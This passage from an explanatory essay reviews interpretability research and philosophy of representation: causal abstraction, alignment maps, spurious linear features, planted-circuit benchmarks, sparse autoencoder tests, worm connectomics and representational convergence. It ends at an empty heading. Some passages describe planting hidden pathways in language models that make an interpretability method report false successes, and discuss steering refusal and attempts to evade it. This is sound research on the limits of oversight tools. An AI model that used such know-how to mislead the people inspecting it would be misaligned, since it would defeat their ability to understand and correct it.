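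| k₁ to k₄ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 0.01 | 0 |
| C, read from the network | 0 | 1 |
| B₁ and B₂ in the algorithm | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| C in the algorithm | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm predicts the network's output both times. A little algebra shows that it always will, provided that every input is 0 or 1. Call the gap between the first two inputs d₁ and the gap between the last two d₂. Then

y = max(0, |d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

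This is 0 when the gaps are equal and 0.01 when they are not. Replacing h₃ and h₄ combines the first gap from one input with the second gap from another, and the formula covers every combination.

In trained networks, variables rarely line up this neatly with groups of neurons. When Geiger and other colleagues trained a network on the task, they could not find groups of neurons that matched B₁ and B₂. They found a match after rotating a layer's activations, so that each variable corresponded to directions rather than neurons. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation to make interchange interventions on the network give the answers the algorithm predicts. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new interventions on which the network and the algorithm agree.

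### Content from causal role

Geiger and colleagues suggest that activations inherit their content from the variable they correspond to. Suppose that x₃ and x₄ represent the expressions on two faces. Then h₃ and h₄ together represent whether the expressions match. They carry that information, and the network uses it to reach its answer. They can also be wrong. If both faces are smiling and an experimenter sets h₃ and h₄ to unequal values, the network treats the expressions as different.

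This proposal takes the contents of the inputs and outputs as given. It can explain how a state in the middle of a network comes to mean "same", but only once something else has settled what the network is comparing. The dispute over whether the frog represents "fly" or "small dark moving thing" is about the content of the input, so the proposal does not resolve it.

Natural errors raise another problem, because they can be described in two ways. For the input (200, 0, 1, 0), neither pair matches, so the network above should answer "yes". But y = 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "no". We could say that the network is carrying out the original algorithm and has misrepresented the second pair as matching, or that it is perfectly carrying out a different algorithm, one that ignores a gap less than 1/199 the size of the other. The second description fits the network's behaviour better, but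 under it the network never makes an error. Geiger and colleagues accept that misrepresentation may require preferring a simpler algorithm to a more accurate one. They suggest two possible grounds for this preference. The larger system may correct the output as a mistake, or simpler algorithms may lead to better predictions.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

Rotations are only one kind of alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, however complicated. They proved that every network then matches every algorithm for the task it performs, under five assumptions:

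1. The possible inputs are countable, which means that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. All finite strings of text meet this condition.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one activation to spare in each layer.
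5. The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes.

The proof constructs a map that does the algorithm's computation itself. In a layer with two activations, for example, the second assumption allows the map to translate the activations for input number 3 into the code (3, 3), those for input number 7 into (7, 7), and so on. The first number in the code corresponds to one of the algorithm's variables. Because that number identifies the input, we can use it to work out what value the variable should have.

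If we run the network on input 3 but take the first number from input 7, we get the code (7, 3), which no input produces by itself. We have not yet fixed which activations this code translates back into, so we can choose ones that make the network give the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and we cannot run out of them because there are uncountably many, while the codes are countable. Repeating this layer by layer gives a perfect match between the network and the algorithm.

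The match shows nothing about how the network reaches its answers. Similarly, an interpreter who knew all the answers to a quiz could make any contestant they translated for seem to know them.

A map can exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of different complexity. The most powerful were small reversible neural networks. On the task of comparing two pairs, simpler maps that only rotate the data matched the algorithm well in the first layers of a trained network but much less well in the third. This difference seemed to show where the network made its comparisons, but it disappeared with the most powerful maps, which matched almost perfectly in every layer. Those maps also reached over 80% accuracy in a network with random settings, which cannot do the task.

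The results for language models were more extreme. The task was to name the person who receives something, as in the sentence about Mary and John at the shop, and the algorithm's one inner variable recorded the order of the names. Accuracy reached 100% on untrained models, which the theorem does not cover because they cannot do the task. An untrained model's activations still contain information about the names, and the map can learn to turn that information into activations that produce the right name.

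Training reduced how complex the map had to be. A model with 410 million parameters began to succeed at the task after about 3,000 training steps. Maps with eight layers matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later in training, and linear maps came close only when the model was fully trained.

One algorithm for the pairs task, which copies the first item and then works out the rest in a single step, scored only about 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, since the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists.

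They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss information that a network stores in some other form, but if they allow any map, a perfect score is uninformative.

### Many explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that a network can have many explanations even without elaborate maps. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm can compute this in many ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the other way round.

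The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search exhaustively. One common approach is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task alone, and work out what each neuron in it does. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly, and could label each circuit's neurons with logical operations in about 536 consistent ways on average. The other approach is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms, and both matched perfectly, in 159 ways in total.

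As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of networks matched the algorithms in exactly one way. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but this effect levelled off after four tasks.

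These counts probably overstate the difficulty for a realist. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network may contain two copies of a variable, just as two areas of a monkey's brain may each be enough to produce a decision. Two different algorithms also matched perfectly, which is more troubling because researchers usually take a perfect match as evidence for the algorithm they had in mind. Nobody has searched a large language model in this way, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s.

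### Restricting the map

Researchers usually respond to the dilemma by allowing only linear maps. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use information in a linear form. Some small networks store sequences non-linearly, but Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a variable with causal effects this way.

Linear maps can also give misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones ("The woman next to the counter are"). Neither competent English speakers nor the language model Pythia-1B follows this rule. The researchers still found a linear map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, under which swapping the subject's gender between sentences pushed the model towards the verb form that the rule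 predicts.

An invented example with two activations shows how. Let g be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". Let n control the verb, which is plural when n is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for each. Now define

u = g, v = n − g

We can recover the activations from g = u and n = u + v. The man's sentence has (u, v) = (−1, 0) and the woman's has (1, −2). If we put the woman's u into the man's sentence, we get (1, 0), so g = 1 and n = 1, and the verb becomes plural. If we put the man's u into the woman's sentence, n becomes −3 and the verb stays singular. Gender seems to control the verb because changing u while v is fixed changes both g and n, although their directions are separate in the network.

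Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion that works through a direction that is never active in normal use. Here, the network may regularly use both directions for other purposes, so checking for abnormal activations may not expose the mistake.

The rule about gender is implausible, but the same study also tested a plausible one. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens, and a benchmark for interpretability methods had proposed that language models do this too. The study found a map for Llama-3.1-8B under which swapping in the "carry" from another sum changed the answer by ten, for example from 91 to 81. But ablating the two directions involved reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model might have compensated, as they do in other ablation experiments, but this is still good evidence that the model hardly uses those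 directions to add.

Another check is to see where the activations for ordinary inputs lie. For real subject-verb agreement, activations for plural subjects already lay in the region where the model produces plural verbs. In the two spurious cases, the activations for different inputs differed along one direction, but the output changed along another.

### New inputs and simpler maps

Researchers could instead require a match to hold for new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, the match did not hold. A map that has memorised answers for particular names should fail this way.

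Geiger and colleagues think this requirement reflects the purpose of explanations. A child who uses the simple algorithm to compare pairs of shapes and faces should also be able to compare arrows pointing up and down, once they can tell the arrows apart. Geiger's group cites a finding by Jing Huang and colleagues that locating variables with linear maps helped to predict whether a language model would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

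It is less clear how different the new inputs have to be. Sutter and colleagues' maps for untrained networks did well on test examples not used to fit them, as did the maps in *Parasite Features*, so holding back some examples of the same type is not enough. Comparing the results with those from untrained networks, as researchers also do to check decoders, would help to show when a map is powerful enough to match almost anything.

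Another option is to penalise complexity, so that a simple map with a good match scores higher than a complex map with a perfect one. The language-model results make this attractive, since simpler maps were enough as the model learned. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Researchers did not resolve the same argument about how powerful a probe should be. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in the exclusive-or network either, and Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a quite different explanation because it involves one more neuron.

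Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same algorithm without specifying what it is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the behaviour in question. If the two networks use the same algorithm, each should resemble the other about as closely as it resembles its own variants. On the task with Mary and John, the average score (where 1 means the networks are indistinguishable by this test) was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models. Within the two families it was 0.73 and 0.92. This fits earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. The test can show that studying a small model is a good way to learn about a large one, but researchers still have to interpret the small one.

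### Which claims the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues offer a more general remedy, which is to match each claim to the evidence for it. For a model that refuses harmful requests, their three steps support the following claims:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal here |
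| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal on the prompts tested | This is the mechanism for refusal, or it will work against new attempts to evade it |
| For one harmful request that the model answered, a particular change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked in that case | The same change would work for other requests |

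An interchange intervention belongs in the second row. If it succeeds, the activations are sufficient to change the output, at least on average. Calling them "the" mechanism also implies that the model needed them to produce the behaviour and that no other part could have taken their place. Sufficiency does not establish this, since each of the 85 circuits in the exclusive-or network was sufficient.

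For the third row, an experimenter can run the same prompt through an artificial network again with the change in place. Joshi and colleagues think that claims about necessity require more than this, because researchers must also specify what stays fixed. If later layers compensate for a missing part, the answer depends on whether researchers let them.

Steering experiments, such as the one with the "desperate" vector, show that researchers can use a direction to control a model's behaviour. To show that the direction is also a variable in the model's own processing, Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that it has the same effect on new kinds of text, that it affects little else, and ideally that it is part of an algorithm that matches the model under intervention. Testing for such a match again raises the problem of choosing a map.

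### A fact about the network or a choice?

Once researchers have chosen a class of maps, it is a matter of fact whether a network matches an algorithm under one of them. Realists and pragmatists disagree about what justifies that choice.

An alignment map works much like Egan's realization function, which groups physical states into vehicles. Egan treats vehicles as real because of their causal organisation, but the theorem shows that causal organisation does not single out any vehicles if the grouping can be as complicated as we like. This gives some support to Mace and Roskies, who suspected, for a different reason, that pragmatism about content would lead to pragmatism about vehicles. Egan can reply that she never meant to allow arbitrary groupings, but she then needs to exclude them on a principle that does not depend on anyone's purposes.

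Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit in which gate D₁ compares the first pair of inputs, but no other gate uses its result. Gate D₂ takes all four inputs and produces the final answer in one step. We can define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as 1 when D₁ and D₂ are equal and 0 otherwise. These variables always have the values that the simple algorithm gives them. But to "set B₁ to 0", an experimenter has to fix D₁ at 0 and also rewire D₂ so that it computes only whether the second pair differs.

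Geiger and colleagues accept that this circuit implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation lets an experimenter control it in all the ways the algorithm describes. Many people would still say that the circuit does not really compare the pairs separately. Geiger and colleagues think that people resist because the explanation seems poor, and that what makes an explanation good depends partly on what people want to predict. The best restriction on maps may therefore differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task. Sun and Toneva reach a similar view after finding that comparing algorithms without first choosing a level of detail led to absurd results.

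A realist can reasonably reply that the two circuits differ in how much of the computation the map does. In the first network, the later activations compare the two results, and the map only reads them off. In the circuit with the idle gate, the rewiring supplies a step that the circuit never carries out. In Sutter and colleagues' proof, the map computes the algorithm's answer and the network only outputs it. These differences between the systems don't depend on what anyone wants to explain. To turn this into a test, however, the realist needs a measure of how much a map contributes, and researchers have been unable to agree on this measure of complexity. Sutter and colleagues say that the close link between linear maps and a model's actual performance inclines them towards linear representations, but that they cannot formally justify this preference.

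Joshi and colleagues illustrate the limits of evidence with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only someone with a magnet can tell them apart. What we can discover about a network likewise depends on how we can interact with it. If every cheerful text in an experiment is also about holidays, no analysis of the results will separate the sentiment from the topic. The filing was magnetised before anyone brought a magnet, so a limit on what we can detect does not show that there is nothing further to find. It therefore does not establish the conclusion a pragmatist may draw, that representations are relative to our methods.

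Researchers often don't need a unique answer. Joshi and colleagues suggest that to sort texts into two classes, it is enough to know the activations up to any transformation that keeps the classes linearly separable. Steering may require only the group of directions in which several related concepts lie. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual variable, so it depends most on which of the competing maps is right.

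## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

Researchers can check a method by using it on a system that people built and fully understand. If the method describes that system wrongly, a similar result from a brain or a trained network deserves less trust. Even if the description is right, researchers still have to ask whether the known system resembles the brain or network in the ways that matter.

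### A microprocessor as a laboratory animal

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its roughly 3,500 transistors, or electrical switches, connect, so it could be simulated exactly. Jonas and Kording treated three video games as the chip's behaviours.

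First they disabled each transistor in turn, by leaving it stuck "on", and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game:

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

Jonas and Kording consider it grossly misleading to call one of the 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist might, because each transistor helps with some simple operation, such as adding two digits. Suppose a transistor helps to carry a one, and Donkey Kong is the only tested game that needs to carry a one before its first frame. Of the tested games, disabling the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop any untested game that needed carrying that early. The lesion shows that the transistor is causally relevant to the game, but not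 what the transistor does.

They also plotted tuning curves, which show how a cell's firing rate varies with a feature of a stimulus. They counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on, and compared the spike rate with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but the five in their examples are not directly involved in setting it. Their activity and the brightness probably both changed from one stage of a game to the next.

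Analysing the connections gave mixed results. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their wiring found some real groups, such as those that store values, but it also suggested several types of transistor, although the chip has only one. Another analysis used Granger causality, which treats X as a possible cause of Y if X's past improves predictions of Y. It correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect its accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But during Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and during Donkey Kong it reported communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently.

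Jonas and Kording themselves raise the main objections to comparing the chip with a brain. A small team designed the chip in a few years, whereas brains evolved. Neurons are noisy, have far more inputs than transistors, and can take over from damaged neighbours. Large brains also have more specialised parts. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences are a reason for caution, but think most of them should make the chip easier to understand.

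The lesion result is also weaker evidence about brains because no transistor could be specialised for one game. The chip reads each game from memory and runs them all on the same transistors. In a brain, learning changes the connections between neurons, so some cells can specialise, such as a mouse's place cells for a reward zone. Jonas and Kording also simulated only the start of each game. They say they would learn more from lesions if they could control which instructions the chip was carrying out, much as neuroscientists design tasks to try to isolate one ability.

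The tuning result is harder to dismiss. It shows that a component's activity can correlate strongly with a feature even if the component does not help process that feature. This could happen in a brain as well as in a chip, though the experiment can't show how often it does.

### Networks with a planted algorithm

*InterpBench* (2024) uses the same approach on transformers, the type of network behind language models. The researchers start with a short program in RASP, a language whose operations match what a transformer's parts can do, and use a compiler called Tracr to turn it into a transformer that runs the program. Because compiled networks have unnatural settings, the researchers then train another network to use the same circuit. The training requires interchange interventions on the circuit to have the effects expected from the program, and penalises any contribution from parts outside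 the circuit. This produced 86 small networks with known circuits and fairly natural settings.

The researchers then tested methods that search for circuits automatically. ACDC, which removes connections and keeps those that matter to the output, was substantially better at finding the true circuits than subnetwork probing, which learns which parts to keep. ACDC did about as well as a version of edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of each connection without removing it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends the test from finding circuits to explaining them. Its benchmark uses the original programs to label what 163 components in 84 circuits do, so researchers can check an AI agent's explanations against these labels.

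Without a known answer, researchers usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They replace the signals that come from outside the circuit and measure how closely the output still matches the whole network's. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether this score favours the better of two circuits. They took the known circuits of ten InterpBench networks and made altered versions of the same size by swapping some parts for others. They counted a circuit as better if it gave the whole network's answer more often on 100 new inputs. The table gives the lowest and highest rates, across the ten networks, at which faithfulness favoured the worse circuit:

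| Replacement for outside signals | Known circuit against an altered one | Two altered circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Values from other inputs | 0% to 9% | 1% to 16% |
| Average values | 0% to 16% | 1% to 22% |
| Zeros | 0% to 77% | 8% to 70% |

Some of these mistakes were large. In one network, with zeros in place of the outside signals, the circuits wrongly ranked higher on faithfulness matched the network's answers 61 percentage points less often, on average, than the better circuits they were compared with.

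Geng and colleagues think the replacements partly cause the wrong rankings, because they give the circuit inputs it would not normally receive. Restoring some of the original signals corrected the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases. Their measure of which circuit is better also replaces signals from outside the circuit with values from other inputs, so it does not directly measure the true mechanism. But the known circuits gave the network's answer at least 97% of the time on this measure, which suggests it is a reasonable guide.

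*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) added hidden pathways, rather than an algorithm, to four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every ordinary test prompt and become active only when an intervention pushes later activations outside their normal range. The researchers then applied distributed alignment search, which looks for directions that make interchange interventions succeed. On a task involving gender, most of the method's successes with three families of hidden pathway came through those pathways.

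The search should have failed when the researchers barred it from the directions that the model uses, but it still appeared to succeed, mostly through the planted pathways. On the gender task, checking that the changed activations looked normal at the point of intervention would not have caught the misleading interventions, which looked, if anything, more normal than the sound ones. Penalising abnormal activations in later layers worked better. In GPT-2, this penalty redirected the unrestricted search to the natural mechanism, but the restricted search still produced false successes.

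### Rebuilding activations without finding the features

Researchers can test sparse autoencoders on artificial activations made by adding up known directions. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) pairs each learned direction with a true one and scores the match by

average of |w · d|

where w is the learned direction, d is its true partner, and both have length 1. Suppose the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an autoencoder learns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). By adding and subtracting these, it could rebuild every point exactly, but it would score only 0.8. Researchers hope that limiting the number of directions in use at once will prevent such mistakes, since the wrong directions need two terms where the right ones need one.

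*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether autoencoders that reconstruct activations well also find the directions used to build them. The test used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. The researchers gave the autoencoders the correct number of directions and the correct number to use at once (20). Three designs accounted for 67% to 73% of the variation in the activations but found almost none of the true directions. A fourth design, TopK, found nearly all of them in one setting, so the task was sometimes possible. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features.

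Other scores may mislead too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses an artificial model with 16,384 known features to check whether the scores researchers use on real language models rise when an autoencoder recovers more of those features.

### Equal features, unequal activity

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, controlled what networks learned and left training to determine how. In their simplest experiment, a network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had to report two features of five of them:

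easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network trained to output two features of its inputs. The easy feature repeats one input, and the hard feature is 1 when an odd number of the other four inputs are 1. The network learned to output both perfectly, even for examples not used in training. It computed both outputs from the same layer of activations, so the two features had equivalent roles there. But the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variation in that layer, and the hard one for only about 5%.

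Methods that depend on variation in the activations can therefore miss the hard feature. In principal components analysis, the two largest components clustered the activations by the easy feature and showed almost no trace of the hard one. In representational similarity analysis, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature.

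Interventions, however, showed that the hard feature was no less important to the output than the easy one. The researchers measured how the activations changed with each feature, then added or subtracted that change. They could flip either answer without affecting the other, except when they made an extremely large change to the hard feature. Flipping the hard answer took a smaller change to the activations. In a simple case where each feature moves the activations a fixed distance along its own direction, variation grows with the square of the distance, so a feature with ten times the variation moves them only √10, or about 3.2, times as far.

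Two causes explain most of the gap. Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned first tend to take up more of the variation. Networks can also compute a hard feature in more ways, so the related activity may be spread over several intermediate steps. When the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and counted all activity related to its four inputs, the gap disappeared. The bias can also reverse in some designs. Some image networks devoted more activity to colour, the easiest feature to learn, but a common design called ResNet devoted more to shape, the hardest. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming it always favours easy features.

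Lampinen and colleagues leave open whether brains have similar biases. If they do, the study of monkeys judging motion and colour could have missed a variable that the monkeys used but that produced little variation, because it kept only the twelve patterns that accounted for most of the variation between cells.

### The worm's wiring and its signals

The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons. It is a partial test case because biologists have mapped the connections between these neurons but do not know the algorithms they carry out. The microprocessor could be simulated exactly because engineers knew both its wiring and how each transistor responds to its inputs.

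Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, traced where signals go by using light to activate one neuron at a time in 113 worms and recording how other neurons responded. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all pairs in the head, and 6% passed a strict test for a reliable response. Neurons were more likely to respond to each other if they were directly connected.

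The researchers then built a model that predicted each response from the wiring, using gene activity to estimate whether a connection excites or inhibits. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, but the model's R² for the size of the responses was below 0, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average every time. Adjusting the strength and sign of the connections to fit the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

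Some signals travel outside the wiring. The neuron RID affected three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would not respond. The responses were weaker or absent in mutant worms that have trouble releasing certain chemicals outside their synapses, the junctions between neurons. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only in this way.

Grouping the neurons by wiring also gives different results from grouping them by signalling. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) sorted the same 188 head neurons into 20 groups by their connections and six by their signals. Agreement between the two groupings was 0.105, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The clear exception was the pharynx, the feeding organ, whose neurons have very few connections with the other neurons.

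The same laboratory later got much better predictions from the wiring. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a model that could use only the known connections but was fitted to the responses of stimulated worms. Its predictions correlated with the responses of other worms 92% as strongly as responses in two sets of worms correlated with each other. If the correlation between the two sets were 0.5, for example, the model's would be 0.46. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, and extra connections did not help.

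The wiring therefore constrains how signals flow, but researchers needed stimulation experiments to find out what each connection does. In The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, says signals outside synapses may still be very important for individual connections. The neuroscientist Hannes Buelow, who was not involved, called the result evidence of a causal link between wiring and activity, but said the model does not reveal where the causality comes from. The researchers had also immobilised the stimulated worms, whose genetic changes made them less active than normal, so signals may flow differently in a healthy worm looking for food.

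### From planted algorithms to learned ones

A method that recovers a planted algorithm may still fail on a learned one. The networks in *InterpBench* are very small and each runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same parts for many tasks. InterpBench's training also discourages parts outside the intended circuit from contributing, which ordinary training does not do. A method that removes one part at a time could therefore do well on InterpBench and still miss the backup heads in GPT-2. Similarly, tests of sparse autoencoders on artificial data use activations built as sums of separate features, but researchers are still trying to find out whether activations in real networks have this structure.

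Researchers can avoid these differences by testing methods on ordinary language models, but then they no longer know the right answer. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models in their benchmark, *MIB*. They scored how well each method located a variable by testing whether interventions on that variable had the expected effects. Distributed alignment search did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear maps achieved substantial improvements in a later competition on the same benchmark.

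Those improvements are hard to interpret because a sufficiently flexible map can match a network to almost any algorithm, though the new methods may have found variables that linear maps miss. Distributed alignment search may also succeed through the wrong mechanism in ordinary models. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports possible cases in an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, but that model has no planted pathway that could confirm them.

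Planted algorithms also can't test whether a method correctly identifies what a network represents, because the programmer supplies the labels. A program that counts opening brackets and one that counts the letter "x" could compile into the same network if the programmers used the same input number for the two symbols. A method that recovered every step of the calculation still couldn't identify which symbol the network was counting.

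## Whether one account fits both animals and artificial networks

A programmer can decide that a planted algorithm counts brackets, but nobody decided what the frog's optic fibres represent, or what most of the internal states that a network develops in training represent. Researchers have to work that out from the causes, effects and history of those fibres and states. One account of representation will cover both animals and networks if the same kinds of fact determine what their states represent, but not if representation depends on something that only animals have.

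### The same tests for both

The case for a single account starts from tests that researchers can apply to any system. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes conditions that philosophers worked out for brains and turns them into tests for language models. In one of Harding's invented examples, the model BERT rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it has taken "waltzes" for a verb. Harding thinks that a claim like this presupposes three things:

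1. Information: the model's activations carry information about which words are nouns and which are verbs.
2. Use: the model uses that information to judge sentences.
3. Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about a word.

Harding tests whether a network uses information by removing it from the activations, and whether the network misrepresents something by correcting the information there. If BERT accepted the sentence after researchers changed "waltzes" from a verb to a noun in its activations, that would support the suggested explanation that BERT had misrepresented the word. Robinson's experiment introduced an error instead of correcting one, and mice licked too early when a laser made their reward-zone cells fire in the wrong place.

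*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives conditions for representation that are meant to apply to any organised physical system, including a fish or a computer. An internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman leaves misrepresentation out of these conditions because a representation's accuracy explains success or failure only in combination with how the system uses it. Someone who always reads an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who keeps to the highways can do well with a map that is accurate only about the highways.

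The point about explanation is fair, but it does not settle whether the frog represents "fly" or "small dark moving thing", because both meet Yetman's conditions.

The conditions do exclude a look-up table, which stores an answer for each input and so cannot answer a new one. Yetman describes a 2022 experiment in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a language model 60 numerical colour codes with their names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. They then reassigned the names so that every pairing was wrong but the relations among the colours stayed the same, as if someone had rotated a colour wheel under its labels. Those pairings are unlikely to have been in the model's training data, yet it scored 36%, compared with 13% when the pairings were random. It seems to have used the relations among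 the colours instead of recalling each name.

### Does intelligent behaviour require representations?

Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, makes a stronger claim, that any system behaving intelligently in the world must contain representations that reflect the world's structure. The argument begins with a photograph of Poldrack's cat, which has 1,542,984 pixels, each in one of 256 shades of grey. One pixel allows 256 possible images and two allow 65,536. The whole photograph is one of

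256^1,542,984

possible images, a number with about 3.7 million digits. No brain or computer could learn the right response to each of them separately.

Real scenes are a tiny fraction of those images, because physical laws make neighbouring points alike and form large objects from smaller parts. A system organised the same way can learn from far fewer examples. Poldrack thinks this is why networks trained only to label pictures resemble the visual system. Their layers predict the firing of cells in a monkey's visual cortex, with early layers matching early regions and late layers matching late ones. In 2019, Pouya Bashivan and colleagues used such a network to design images that made individual cells in the monkey's visual area V4 fire far more than any available natural image did.

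The argument works well against memorisation, but it is less clear that the structure has to be in internal states that stand for things. A fielder who reaches a ball without representing where it will land, for example, still exploits the physics of falling objects.

Poldrack also thinks that networks offer a way round the disjunction problem. An alteration too small for people to notice can make a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon. The problem is that if the network's "gibbon" state meant "gibbon, or panda altered in this way", the classification would be correct. Poldrack replies that we know the network was trained to label objects correctly, so by that standard it has made an error. This seems right about the network's final answer. But the training objective covers only object labels, not features such as floppy ears or furry legs, so we can't use it to determine what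 a state halfway through the network represents.

### Do different systems converge?

If the world's structure shapes every capable system, different systems should come to organise information in similar ways. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their design and whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. In the hypothesis, images and text correspond to the shadows, and models increasingly recover the reality behind them.

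To compare two models, Huh and colleagues find each item's k nearest neighbours in each model's activations and count how many the models have in common:

alignment = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

If a vision model's ten nearest neighbours for a photograph of a beagle and a language model's ten for its caption have four items in common, the alignment score for that pair is 0.4. Among 78 vision models, those that did better on a range of tasks had more similar representations. Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with vision models. Huh and colleagues add that models are coming to resemble brains, and *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as one more projection of the same reality. Huh and colleagues also note that convergence is limited because different senses pick up different information. Touch, for example, can convey an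 object's shape but not its colour.

Some of the apparent convergence is an artefact of measurement. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that several common similarity scores rise with the number of activations in a layer, even for unrelated models. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates the apparent similarity further, because deeper models have more pairs that could match by chance. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304. If one unrelated pair in a thousand scores highly by chance, the 12-layer models will produce 0.14 chance matches on average and the 48-layer models 2.3.

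Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which items go together and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, the trend towards a shared overall geometry largely disappeared. Models trained on pictures and models trained on text still placed the same items close together, but the distances between items did not match. Since Huh and colleagues mainly counted neighbours, part of their finding still holds, as a more modest claim. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that there is no consensus on what the models are converging to, and that alignment depends on both the models and the data used to compare them.

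Even perfect agreement would not settle what the two systems represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) argues that these measures show that two systems organise information similarly, but not what either system represents, how it uses the information, or when it is in error. In the colour experiment, rotating the labels preserved every relation among the colours but changed which name went with which code, so the relations alone cannot determine which point stands for orange. Landau and Keren recommend studying what the activations do for the system. Many realists would add that we also need to know how the activations came to play that role.

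### Swampman and trained networks

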